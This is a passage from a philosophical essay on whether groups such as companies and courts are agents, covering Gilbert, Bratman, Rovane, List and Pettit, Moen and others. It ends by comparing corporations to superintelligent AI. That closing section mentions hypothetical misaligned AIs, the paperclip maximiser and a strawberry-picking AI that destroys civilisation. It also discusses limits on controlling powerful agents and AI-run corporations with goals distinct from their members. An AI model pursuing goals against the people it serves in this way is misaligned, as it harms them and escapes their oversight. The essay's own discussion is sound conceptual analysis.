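Gilbert herself takes up the objection that joint commitment may be an unnecessary addition to the concepts that already explain how one person acts. Bratman (2008) notes that she treats it as a basic idea and doesn't analyse it further. Gilbert replies that the existing concepts may be unable to explain why José owes it to Marta to keep walking, and that joint commitment also explains other things, such as agreements. The strength of this reply depends on the claim that people walking together owe each other something.

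Even if she is right about that, a plural subject need not be a group agent in Pettit's sense. Marta and José are like the bathers who rescued the child, because nothing about them as a pair determines what they would do if the bank were shut.

### Why Bratman needs no further agent

Michael Bratman thinks that people can act together using little more than the ability to make individual plans. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, points out that someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston has to work out how to get there, and can't consistently buy a ticket to Paris for the same dates. He then describes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston together:

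1. Each intends that the two of them travel there together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Bundling the other person into the boot of a car wouldn't count.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that each respond to what the other does.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

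Every condition concerns what one of the travellers intends or knows, or how their intentions depend on each other. Their coordination then follows from the ordinary requirements on an individual's plans. If one traveller can't manage the luggage alone, the other has to help, or the trip he or she intends won't happen. The account therefore doesn't need a third party who intends the trip. The fourth condition also explains how one person can intend something that takes two, since each can count on the other to continue as long as he or she does.

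Bratman's list doesn't include obligation. He accepts that people walking together often have moral obligations to each other, perhaps because they exchanged promises, but he doubts that shared intention always brings them. He raises the cases of people who walk together only briefly and people who do something immoral together. Gilbert answers that the obligations she has in mind aren't moral. If such obligations exist, Bratman's account of walking together leaves something out, though it isn't obvious that the missing thing is another agent.

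His conditions are meant to be sufficient for acting together, and he leaves open whether they are necessary. They therefore don't rule out group agents, but they do make joint action alone poor evidence for one. He also sets aside the complications of larger groups. The five directors might well share an intention to close the plant, but most of the employees don't, and many won't know about the closure until it is announced. So a realist who says that the whole company closed the plant needs some other explanation.

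### Rovane's rational unity

Carol Rovane (2014) says in *Group Agency and Individualism* that an agent is something that tries to work out what would be best in the light of everything it thinks. This involves removing contradictions among its beliefs, ranking the things it values, identifying its options and seeing what follows. Agents often fail at this, but they must be committed to it, so that they can criticise themselves for failing. On this view, there is an agent wherever thoughts come under a single commitment of this kind, whether they are in one person's head, in several people's heads, or in only part of one person's life.

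Rovane describes how her own department, the philosophy department at Columbia University, revised its doctoral requirements. Some members wanted to require two foreign languages, some wanted serious logic, and some, including Rovane, wanted only a dissertation. Voting on each requirement could have produced an incoherent programme, which the director of graduate studies could have explained to students only by saying that a majority had voted for it for various reasons. The alternative was to pool every consideration and work out what they supported together, whatever individual members thought of them. Rovane could then help to reason about how well students must know a language for it to be useful, even though she would have dropped the language requirement. She says that such thoughts belong to the department and are "literally not mine".

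Robert Oppenheimer organised the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, in a similar spirit. General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Oppenheimer insisted on joint meetings and told the scientists not to arrive with conclusions to defend, because they needed to find out what their combined results meant.

Whether the company decided to close its plant therefore depends on how its directors arrived at their votes. Suppose one director voted for closure because of freight costs, another to weaken the union and a third to please the chairman. They have a majority but no common reason, so Rovane would see little ground for calling them one agent. She would see more if the directors had pooled what they knew about freight, the machines and the company's promises to the town, and had treated their conclusions as binding when they next considered closing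 a plant. Even then the agent might consist of the board and a few managers, not all three thousand employees. Rovane doesn't offer this kind of joint deliberation as a realistic model of how very large groups decide, and she thinks the case for calling a group an agent weakens the further the group departs from the model.

Christine Korsgaard agrees that agents have to achieve unity, but argues that each human being must be one agent because each has only one body to act with. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, replies that coordinating a body is different from reasoning as one. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient soon moves normally again without deliberating about it. Many animals coordinate their bodies well but can't deliberate. So a single body doesn't guarantee a single point of view. Korsgaard's argument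 still has some force, because a director who is torn between staying in a meeting and catching a train can't do both, and something has to settle which one happens.

### Can List and Pettit keep both groups and persons?

List and Pettit also hold that human beings are natural persons, who remain agents in their own right whatever groups they join. They want groups organised to protect their members' interests and not dominate them. Rovane argues that this doesn't fit with their realism about groups.

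If a group is an agent, it has a point of view distinct from its members' and made up of thoughts that occur in their heads. Rovane holds that a thought that belongs to the group's point of view doesn't also belong to the member's, so the member is left with a point of view "somewhat smaller than human size". She calls this rational fragmentation and doesn't consider it a defect. The exception is a group like the political community that Rousseau imagined, which exists only to serve its citizens and whose general will each of them can adopt as their own. She doesn't think that companies, armies or orchestras are like that.

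List and Pettit's procedures therefore face a dilemma. If a procedure just combines the group members' separate views, the result isn't the reasoning of a single agent. If it meets the standards of individual rationality, it is doubtful that the people carrying it out still reason as separate individuals. In reply to Elizabeth Anderson, List and Pettit called it "little short of comic" to suppose that one person contains several identities with voices of their own. Rovane takes the remark as a refusal to accept the conclusion of their own argument.

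List and Pettit can resist by denying that a thought belongs to only one point of view. A party member who gives up a favourite policy so that the party's programme is consistent may be reasoning as one person throughout, about what the party should think. A barrister does something similar for a client. Rovane would say that the department is doing more than imagining another point of view, because its reasoning ends in its own choices and actions. But the barrister's reasoning also ends in action on the client's behalf. Rovane also explains that she may take part because she thinks it better that the department exists and proceeds rationally. That sounds like a whole person's reason for cooperating, so her example doesn't show that List and Pettit must give up the whole person.

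She is more convincing when she denies that biology alone makes someone a unified agent. If she is right, List and Pettit can't justify giving companies fewer rights just by calling people natural and companies artificial. List's later appeal to consciousness avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on how an agent came to exist.

### Four kinds of group

The four criteria give the following verdicts, several of them conditional.

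| Ground for agency | Company | Crowd | Two-person walk | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal decision structure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Successful interpretation | Yes, if it can assess its own attitudes | Usually no | Doubtful, since the two walkers' own attitudes explain it | No |
| Joint commitment | Yes, if members accepted that its procedures would bind them | Only if its members have jointly committed themselves | Yes, as a plural subject | No |
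| Rational unity | Only the part of it that deliberates as one | No | Only if the two deliberate as one | No |

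## The individualist case against group agents

Anyone who doubts that companies are agents still has to explain why people talk about them as if they were. Thomas Hobbes gave an influential answer in the seventeenth century. He thought a group can speak only through a person or body authorised to speak for it, so it is an agent only "by fiction". If a king speaks for the state, the state's will is the king's will. Hobbes held that if an assembly speaks for the state, everyone must treat the majority's voice as the voice of them all.

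Hobbes's fiction gives weight and legitimacy to what the spokesman does. Pettit distinguishes this use from two others, in a classification that Moen (2023) discusses in *Groups as fictional agents*. One is only shorthand, as when someone says that a company lied and means that its executives did. The other is a modelling device, as when scholars of international relations treat countries as players in a game without assuming that they have minds.

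Fictionalists can keep talking in all these ways. Eliminativists think that a proper explanation of what a group does should mention only individuals. Lars Moen defends both positions, which fit together well enough because the fiction is convenient even though it isn't needed in the real explanation.

Pettit rejects all three kinds of fictionalism. Against Hobbes, he argues that a group can't simply treat the majority's voice as its own, because the majority may contradict itself. Against the modellers, he follows Dennett in arguing that a group's agency is not fictional if treating the group as an agent reliably makes sense of its behaviour. Moen accepts the first point but not the second. He appeals to a principle that List and Pettit also accept, that one should ascribe no more mentality to a system than one needs to understand it. If the members' own beliefs and preferences explain what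 the group does, successful predictions don't justify adding a group mind. Moen therefore has to show that those beliefs and preferences explain the group's behaviour even in a discursive dilemma, where the group's view differs from what most members think.

### How a false vote changes the group's view

The contract court ran into its dilemma because all three judges voted as they believed. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) argues that members of a group often have a reason to vote against their beliefs. Suppose the court uses the premise-based procedure, deriving its verdict from its votes on whether there was a contract (p) and whether it was breached (q). Judge A believes there was a contract but no breach, and cares most about getting the defendant off. If everyone votes sincerely, the defendant loses, so A votes against p.

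| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | p and q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | believes yes, votes no | no | no |
| Judge B | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Court | no | yes | no |

The court now rejects both p and "p and q", although A and B believe p. Voting this way cannot give A a worse verdict. If C votes sincerely, A's false vote changes the verdict to the one A wants. If C also votes strategically, against q, the court would reach that verdict anyway. The majority views are consistent, too, so the procedure has nothing to correct.

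Suppose instead that A mainly wants the court to recognise the contract, and C mainly wants it to recognise the breach. Under the premise-based procedure, both can vote sincerely, and the court finds the defendant liable. If the court votes directly on liability and then adjusts its findings on the contract and the breach to fit, A and C each have a reason to vote for liability, against their own belief, because that verdict commits the court to both findings, and the defendant is again found liable. If A and C care mainly about the verdict, the defendant goes free under either procedure. Moen finds the same pattern with a third procedure, which adopts the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' votes.

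Realists stressed that the same opinions can lead to different verdicts under different procedures, and took this as a sign that the group forms its own view. Moen replies that when members adapt their votes to the procedure, the result depends on what they want, whichever procedure the group uses. The court found no contract because A wanted the defendant to go free, and someone who thinks of the court as an agent weighing its judges' evidence will miss this.

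That is clearly the right explanation of the example, but the result is less general than Moen suggests. If A were as keen for the court to deny the breach as to recognise the contract, a vote for liability would achieve only half of what A wanted. Whether A should vote that way would then depend on how the court adjusts its findings, so the procedure would matter.

Moen's later paper adds that someone has to decide what the group votes on. If A sets the agenda and puts only liability to the vote, the defendant goes free. If A puts both grounds to the vote and lets the verdict follow, the defendant loses, provided everyone votes sincerely. Moen says we can understand either outcome as the work of the person who set the agenda. But this explanation fits either outcome, so it is weak without independent evidence of what that person wanted. In many groups, the law or an old rule also settled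 the agenda before the current members joined.

Clever design cannot remove the opportunity to manipulate. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting procedure with at least three possible outcomes is manipulable unless it is a dictatorship, meaning that under some pattern of opinions, somebody could change the result by voting insincerely. Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgments on connected questions. These results leave open whether anyone would want to manipulate the vote, and Moen's argument depends on whether they would.

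### Beliefs that no member holds

Moen also argues that insincere votes can make a group believe something that all its members know to be false. In his example, a party with three members will support cutting greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts that emissions cause global warming, that cuts won't harm the economy and that cuts won't intolerably restrict liberty. All three members believe that emissions cause warming. A also accepts the other two conditions, but B thinks that cuts would harm the economy, and C thinks that they would restrict liberty too much. Sincere votes would commit the party to the cuts. B and C want to prevent this and are unsure how others will vote, so they vote against all three conditions. As a result, the party denies that emissions cause warming.

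An agent should generally believe what the available evidence supports. When it doesn't, Dennett expects a special explanation, such as misleading surroundings or information that was too hard to gather. Neither applies to the party, since the evidence was plain and every member had seen it. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) compares such a group to a computer that no longer types the letter L because someone has spilled water on the keyboard. Knowing what the computer is designed to do won't explain the fault, so one has to look at its parts, which in a group are the members.

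The example needs peculiar voters. If A votes sincerely, B's false vote about warming affects the policy only if C also denies warming but accepts both of the other conditions. B could achieve nearly as much by voting against those two conditions instead, and even a slight wish to keep the party from looking foolish would be enough reason to do so. Real parties do sometimes deny awkward facts, but an observer who knew that a party was determined to oppose emission cuts might well predict that it would deny the science, without knowing anything about its members. So a group with a false belief of this kind can still be predictable as a group.

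### Deliberation and sincerity

Pettit prefers to resolve inconsistency by having members talk and vote again, as in the straw-vote procedure. Moen thinks this weakens the case for group agents. The members find out how the others voted, bargain, and settle on the outcome that suits them best, and all the reasoning happens in their heads. One could call the group an agent, but its agency would be redundant, because describing the members would already explain everything it did. Members may also keep voting insincerely after the discussion. B might learn that an honest vote on warming is safe and still vote against it, in case someone else is lying or changes their mind.

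Bargaining describes some of these discussions better than others. In the party that had promised more spending without higher taxes, at least one member had to give up a favoured policy so that the party would have a defensible programme. Moen can count the wish for a defensible programme as one of that member's preferences, but describing that preference requires mentioning what the party had already promised and what would be consistent with it. An explanation in terms of individuals must therefore still refer to the party's position, though a fictionalist could say that the position exists only in the members' minds and in the minutes.

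List and Pettit know that members may vote strategically, and say that their theory should work for "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient". The first of their two remedies is to choose a procedure that suits what the members care about. The group can vote on the premises if members care about the reasons for a decision, or on the conclusion if they care about the outcome. Nobody then gains by lying. Moen replies that this gives the members the same result they would have got by voting strategically under the other procedure. The remedy also works only if the members all care about the same propositions.

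The second remedy is to change what members care about, for example by building a culture in which people admire honest voters and look down on tactical ones. Moen thinks this would work only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval, and gave that approval for honesty. He doubts the third condition, since a majority that got the result it wanted by lying is unlikely to disapprove of the lie. List and Pettit themselves find it hard to see how a group could bring about the change.

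Moen concedes that if members did prefer honesty, the group would control its own judgments and we would have to treat it as an agent to understand it. His objection therefore depends partly on how members behave, which may differ from group to group. Judge A might have to publish an opinion arguing that there was no contract, and colleagues and lawyers could look for flaws in it. A committee member who votes by secret ballot doesn't have to defend the vote. Moen's argument is therefore a serious problem for the committee, but perhaps only an occasional one for the court.

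### Whether a person's parts also compete

A realist can object that people mislead themselves too. Moen imagines Linda, who rejects the evidence that emissions cause warming because she doesn't want to consume less. She would accept it if it had no bearing on how she lives. If competing parts of Linda produced her false belief, much as B and C produced the party's, competition among members would be no reason to deny that the party is an agent.

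Moen answers that Linda has no parts with beliefs and desires of their own. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the tricks people use to control themselves and saw nothing mysterious in them. Someone who closes their eyes to resist another piece of cake is one person with a strategy. Economists have modelled such a person as a far-sighted planner in charge of several short-sighted doers, but Moen doesn't think the model reveals real agents inside the person. He makes a similar point about List and Pettit's comparison of a group's members to neurons, which don't adjust their signals to get the decision they prefer.

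Moen is probably right about neurons, and Rovane's view that one human being can contain several agents is too controversial to refute him. But his argument from false beliefs was that a group isn't an agent if it rejects plain evidence when nothing in its surroundings explains why. Linda does that too, whatever is going on inside her, and she is still an agent. So this kind of failure can't by itself disqualify the party. If the party is disqualified because its parts are agents, Moen would need to say why a whole can't be an agent if its parts are, and the possibility of false beliefs doesn't explain that.

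### Groups that are not fully rational

In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (2017), Brian Flanagan draws a different conclusion from the same voting problems. Flanagan starts from the result that the rules people actually use to work out a group's intentions can't guarantee that those intentions fit its beliefs. Either some group intentions don't follow from the members' attitudes by a rule, or some aren't rational. List and Pettit choose the first option, but Flanagan thinks this overlooks how anyone finds out what a group intends.

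A prime minister's spokesman can ask the prime minister what he intends, without knowing anything about his brain. A court's spokesman can't ask the court, because there are only the judges, so he needs a rule for getting from their votes to the court's decision. Flanagan infers that any group intention we can identify must follow from such a rule, and therefore that some group intentions aren't rational.

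He illustrates this with *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater*, a 1949 United States Supreme Court case. Five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia bring certain cases in federal courts. Three of the five relied on one ground and two on another, and a majority of the Court rejected each ground. Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but nobody doubted that the Court had made a decision.

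Flanagan prefers to hold such groups to a lower standard of rationality, which rules out preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, but allows a decision that doesn't fit the group's reasons. A sceptic who believes that agents must be rational could instead conclude that such groups are not agents. Flanagan's argument has less force against a group that votes on which of its conflicting judgments to revise. He grants that the result could be both rational and derived from a rule, and objects only that people don't usually identify group intentions in this way. The argument therefore applies mainly to bodies like the Supreme Court, which count votes without then reconsidering their judgments.

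### Objections that reach beyond voting

Most of a company's staff never vote on anything, but they can still mislead it. Moen uses a case from Dietrich and List in which different subgroups decide different premises. In a company, the engineers might decide whether a safety guard would work, and the accountants whether the company can afford it. The engineers think it would work but is too expensive, while the accountants think it is affordable but useless. If both departments report honestly, the company buys a guard that nobody thinks it should buy. Either department can prevent this by lying about the question it was given. The problem of insincerity therefore affects any group that relies on its members for information. A company has more ways to catch the lie than a committee does, because it can test the guard or check the accounts.

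In *Why Change the Subject?*, András Szigeti (2014) argues that groups don't reason, even when their members vote honestly. He accepts that a group can have a view that none of its members holds, and that this view can be rational or irrational. But someone has to choose the procedure that keeps the group's views consistent. If an administrator imposes it, an individual has made the group rational. If the members vote on it, they need a procedure for that vote, which someone also has to choose, and so on. Szigeti also thinks that a group's supposed reasons are really reasons for its members, who should consider how their votes will combine. On his account, when each member votes sensibly and the result is a contradiction, the members have failed to consider the combination, and there is no additional thinker who has made a mistake.

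Szigeti's regress would count against every group if it worked, but it seems to prove too much, because no individual chooses their first way of reasoning either. Children get it from their genes and their parents long before they can assess it, and their later reasoning is still their own. A realist can therefore accept that an administrator wrote a group's first rules, so long as the group can later notice when those rules work badly and change them. Szigeti can still insist that individuals do the noticing, but List and Pettit have never denied this, and it is true.

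Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) describes cases in which one person or group does something that counts as another's doing it. When a spokesperson reads a statement, the organisation announces something. When lawyers file papers, a corporation files for bankruptcy, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. The spokesperson's words have this effect only because the people concerned accept that whoever holds the role can speak for the organisation. Ludwig uses this to defend the view that when a group acts, all its members contribute to what happens. Members who stay silent contribute, he argues, by upholding the arrangement that lets the spokesperson speak for the organisation.

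Every group has to act through people, and the role of the lawyers and the rules that people accept are enough to explain why we say "the corporation filed for bankruptcy". Our saying it therefore doesn't show that there is a corporate agent. But individuals also act through proxies, and a woman whose solicitor sells her house is still an agent. The existence of a proxy therefore leaves open whether there is an agent behind it. There plainly isn't one behind a shell company. But if a company has long-standing policies, the lawyers' authority doesn't explain why bankruptcy was the choice that fitted them, and realists think the company's own beliefs and goals do.

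Ludwig has also defended individualism as a method for the social sciences. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela had argued that some people act in a "we-mode", for the group's reasons and under a collective commitment, and that social scientists need group concepts that can't be reduced to concepts about individuals to describe this. In *Methodological Individualism, The We-mode, and Team Reasoning*, Ludwig (2017) holds that an individualist can acknowledge what is distinctive about acting together without adopting such concepts.

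Irina Spiegel thinks the science of human cooperation makes group agents unnecessary. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit with the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies how cooperation evolved. When chimpanzees hunt monkeys together, each tries to catch the prey for itself, and the strongest usually gets the most. Tomasello argues that early humans, who had to hunt together or starve, learned to form a common goal with a partner and to understand both roles in achieving it. Much later, about 150,000 years ago, groups grew too large for everyone to know each other, and people came to rely on conventions that all members of a culture expected one another to follow. Tomasello sometimes calls the partners a "we" or a plural agent, but Spiegel reads this as a metaphor for individuals who have synchronised their intentions.

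List and Pettit could accept nearly all of this. Tomasello's hunters are like the bathers who rescued the child, and List and Pettit don't think such people form a further agent. The evidence concerns how humans became able to cooperate, and it doesn't settle whether a modern company with departments, records and a budget is an agent in its own right.

Spiegel also criticises List and Pettit's argument that we need group agents in order to hold groups responsible when we can't identify the culprits or when the organisation itself is badly designed. She cites the fine of about five billion dollars that American regulators imposed on Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy obtained the data of around 87 million users. An uninvolved employee may lose a job because of a fine on the company, while those who made the decisions escape. List and Pettit reply that punishing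 the group gives its members a reason to restrain whoever acts for it. Both claims are about which penalties work and whom they hurt, and either could be true whether or not Facebook is an agent.

Spiegel's objection to their appeal to simplicity is more important. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more simply than statistical mechanics does, but one can derive them from the behaviour of the particles. She argues that speaking of what a group wants may likewise be simpler, but that this is no reason to believe in anything beyond its members. The comparison also helps the realist, since physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles still believe that gases have temperatures. But it does threaten List's claim that social scientists can't make sense of some groups without ascribing agency to them, because they might not need to if they could follow all the individuals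 involved. Spiegel leaves open whether AI-assisted research could bring this closer, but she admits that the descriptions would become ever more complex, and she doesn't provide one for Facebook.

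## Whether corporations are already superintelligent

Several writers on technology and politics argue that companies are artificial agents that already outdo any human being, and that anyone who worries about superintelligent machines should worry about companies first. Individualists disagree, because they think that calling a company an agent is an exaggeration.

### Artificial agents that outlive their makers

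In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. A company fits this definition. It keeps its knowledge in databases, memos and the heads of its staff, draws conclusions through its business processes, and acts by signing contracts and spending money. Kuipers argues that a large company is also distinct from even the most powerful person in it. Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. A company also has no fixed lifespan, so its investments can keep compounding long after a human investor would have died. Companies that can't hold on to wealth disappear, so the survivors tend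 to act as though they were trying to survive.

The novelist Charlie Stross, in his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* (December 2017), calls companies "very old, very slow" AIs. He thinks that whatever a company's official purpose, such as brewing beer or selling insurance, it also has the unstated goal of generating revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. He compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that would turn everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) discusses a similar example from Elon Musk, in which a strawberry-picking AI destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technologists find this believable because their own companies already behave this way (quoted at length in New Savanna's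 *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses*, 2022).

Danny Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, describes companies as hybrids of people and technology whose goals no longer match those of their founders, shareholders, staff or customers. They can track the details of bills going through Congress, which no individual can, and so influence the government more than individuals do. Hillis also argues that no individual can control a company, citing Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs as many possible states as the system it controls. This seems too quick. The law makes it hard to control everything a company does, but an individual may still be able to control the few things that matter most. A driver can stop a car without tracking every movement inside the engine, and a chief executive can close a division without knowing what everyone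 in it does.

*The Handover*, by the political theorist David Runciman (2023), includes modern states as well as companies. Both are easy to copy from one country to another, and as they spread over the past two centuries, economic growth accelerated and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this the "First Singularity", by analogy with the transformation that some people expect from AI.

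Hillis says most plainly of these writers that companies are superintelligent, but even he thinks they are weaker than people in some respects. Kuipers says that companies lack imagination, and that individuals like Jobs are far better at envisioning products that don't exist yet. Chiang says they lack insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Runciman reads Hobbes as giving the state "superagency" and not superintelligence, since it acts on a scale that no person could match but is no smarter than the people in it. Superagency is probably the most defensible version of the claim. Even the point about long life needs qualifying, because Stross reports that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017.

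### Whether companies have the wrong goals

These comparisons combine three claims: that companies are agents, that their goals conflict with human interests, and that they are superintelligent. Each could be true without the others. List and Pettit's arguments for group agents also apply to a parish council, which is not superintelligent, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but is not an agent.

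Writers on AI call a system *misaligned* if its goals differ from those of the people it ought to serve. The law does not oblige companies to care only about profit, though many people think it does and conclude that companies are bound to be misaligned. Courts have sometimes come close to imposing such a duty. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that directors must run a business primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court found that the founders of Craigslist had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value. But Kuipers points out that courts usually presume that directors are acting in the company's best interests. Directors may also take account of staff, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the long-term interests of shareholders.

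In the extracts on New Savanna, Chiang blames the market instead. He accepts that companies don't operate autonomously and that the people in charge are presumably capable of insight, but he thinks capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the people in charge still make a large difference. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal liability, and even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. A company therefore rarely pursues its interests against the personal interests of everybody in it.

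This restraint may be weakening. Hillis observes that employees could once ignore a company policy that was unkind or made no sense, but now software applies the policy, and they often can't solve a customer's problem even if they want to. In the discussion after his talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people became healthier and had fewer accidents while companies and states grew powerful. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes a similar point, calling corporations sociopaths that have also been "a great force for good". Hillis replied that the outcome depends on the balance of power, which technology has been shifting towards companies. Gopnik's evidence counts against the idea that powerful artificial agents always harm people, but it can't show that the benefits would continue if the balance changed.

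Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers Chiang by classing companies and future AIs, along with evolution, as non-human optimisers. They have some things in common, but the similarity is limited. Evolution optimises relentlessly for reproduction even though it can't think, so a company's relentless pursuit of money isn't evidence of great intelligence.

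### Speed, collective ability and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing system. *Quality superintelligence* thinks better than people do, not just faster or with more minds.

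AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, applies these categories to companies and finds that they come closest to collective superintelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than today's human groups, so no existing company meets his definition.

Yudkowsky agrees that companies are superhuman at work that people can divide up. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But companies are no faster than one person when each step of a task depends on the one before. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains this with two terms from computer networking. *Throughput* is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and *latency* is how long it takes to finish one piece of work. A company can have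 much higher throughput than a person, but its latency is at best equal to that of the people involved, and usually worse. For example, a board may take a month to answer a letter that any of its directors could answer in ten minutes.

On quality, Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could find the best player on its staff, but it wouldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. He also cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov won against a large team of people on the internet. Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. A single chess game is weak evidence for this. His better argument is about internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on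 time. These markets are a known way of pooling what staff know, yet very few companies use them, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

The year in the Go example matters because in 2016 a company did beat one of the world's best players, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol. Whether the company itself was then superhuman at Go depends on whether the program counts as part of it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, see the same difficulty in defining superintelligence by comparison with human groups, because a group could in theory pass any test by building a superintelligence to do the work. They therefore compare an artificial superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform this group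 on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time, so a large company is roughly the benchmark it has to exceed.

### The best of a million ideas

Instead of relying on its smartest employee, a company could ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. Miles uses a simple model to examine how much this would help. The model assumes that the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that each person's idea is independent of everyone else's. If Φ(x) is the chance that one idea falls below x, the chance that all n ideas do is Φ(x)ⁿ, which can be used to calculate the average quality of the best idea. The table gives this quality in standard deviations above the mean and shows what happens when two of the model's assumptions fail.

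| Number of ideas | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Ideas with a correlation of 0.5, perfect judge | Independent ideas, judge's ratings correlate 0.5 with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Even with independent ideas and a perfect judge, the gains from adding people shrink quickly. A million people offer ten thousand times as many ideas as a hundred people, but their best idea is less than twice as far above the mean.

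Real colleagues often have the same training and read the same reports, so their ideas are similar. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, all the figures fall by about 30 per cent, and a million people do only about as well as two thousand independent people.

The last column shows why someone has to recognise the best idea. If a judge's ratings have a correlation of r with true quality, an idea that the judge rates s standard deviations above average is, on average, only r × s above it. The benefit of choosing the top-rated idea is therefore proportional to r. A judge with an r of 0.5 who chooses from a million ideas gets a slightly worse one, on average, than a perfect judge who chooses from a hundred, and a judge with an r of zero does no better than chance. Miles's example is the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against Lee, which looked like a mistake to expert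 commentators but helped to win the game. If someone in a Go-playing company had suggested it, the managers would almost certainly have rejected it.

The model underestimates companies because it treats ideas as separate attempts at the same problem. Engineers can adopt the best proposal and then look for improvements to it. A hundred people who did this three times, choosing perfectly each time, could gain 7.5 standard deviations from only 300 proposals, provided that later improvements vary as much as the first proposals did. This is closer to how a company designs an aircraft, and it can produce things that no member could have thought of alone. The figures also depend on the assumption that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. If brilliant ideas are more common than that, large groups gain more.

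### Whether groups have a general ability

A superintelligence has to be good at nearly everything, so it matters whether a group that is good at one task tends to be good at others. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a range of tasks to 40 groups of three people, and then to 152 groups of two to five. In each study, a single statistical factor accounted for 43 or 44 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or *c*, by analogy with the general factor found in individual intelligence tests.

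*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) summarises their other findings. Groups with a higher *c* did better at draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52) and at an architectural design task (0.28). A group's *c* correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence, and it was higher in groups whose members shared the talking evenly and were good at reading other people's emotions. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014) found a similar factor, which explained 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met in person and 41 per cent among groups that communicated only by text.

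*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of 14 studies covering 1,359 groups in 19 samples, makes the results look less secure. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, but independent researchers never fully did. In the eight samples that allowed the comparison, with 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks. The members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06 in the five samples that measured it, but earlier and larger reviews had put that figure at 0.28, so *c* may predict performance no better than IQ does. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. *High-performing teams* (2024) also found no significant link between a group's intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women in the group.

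Even if *c* were well established, it would be poor evidence that companies are superintelligent. These studies compare small groups with one another on tasks lasting an hour or two. A group could have a high *c* and still do worse at every task than its best member would alone. Nobody has given the tests to a company of ten thousand people.

### When the members are AI systems

Kuipers, Stross, Chiang and Hillis all wrote before AI could solve major open problems in mathematics. In 2017 Stross saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming soon, and in 2019 Hillis wrote that superintelligent AI might arrive at some point, while companies were "a real example now". Since then, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on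 the fluid. AI systems have also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers, written in a form that a computer can check, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Companies are therefore no longer the only working example of a powerful artificial intelligence.

Companies may also come to consist largely of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues draw on List and Pettit's theory to suggest that many AI agents could form a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, with representations and goals distinct from those of its members. It would lack several of the limits on a human company:

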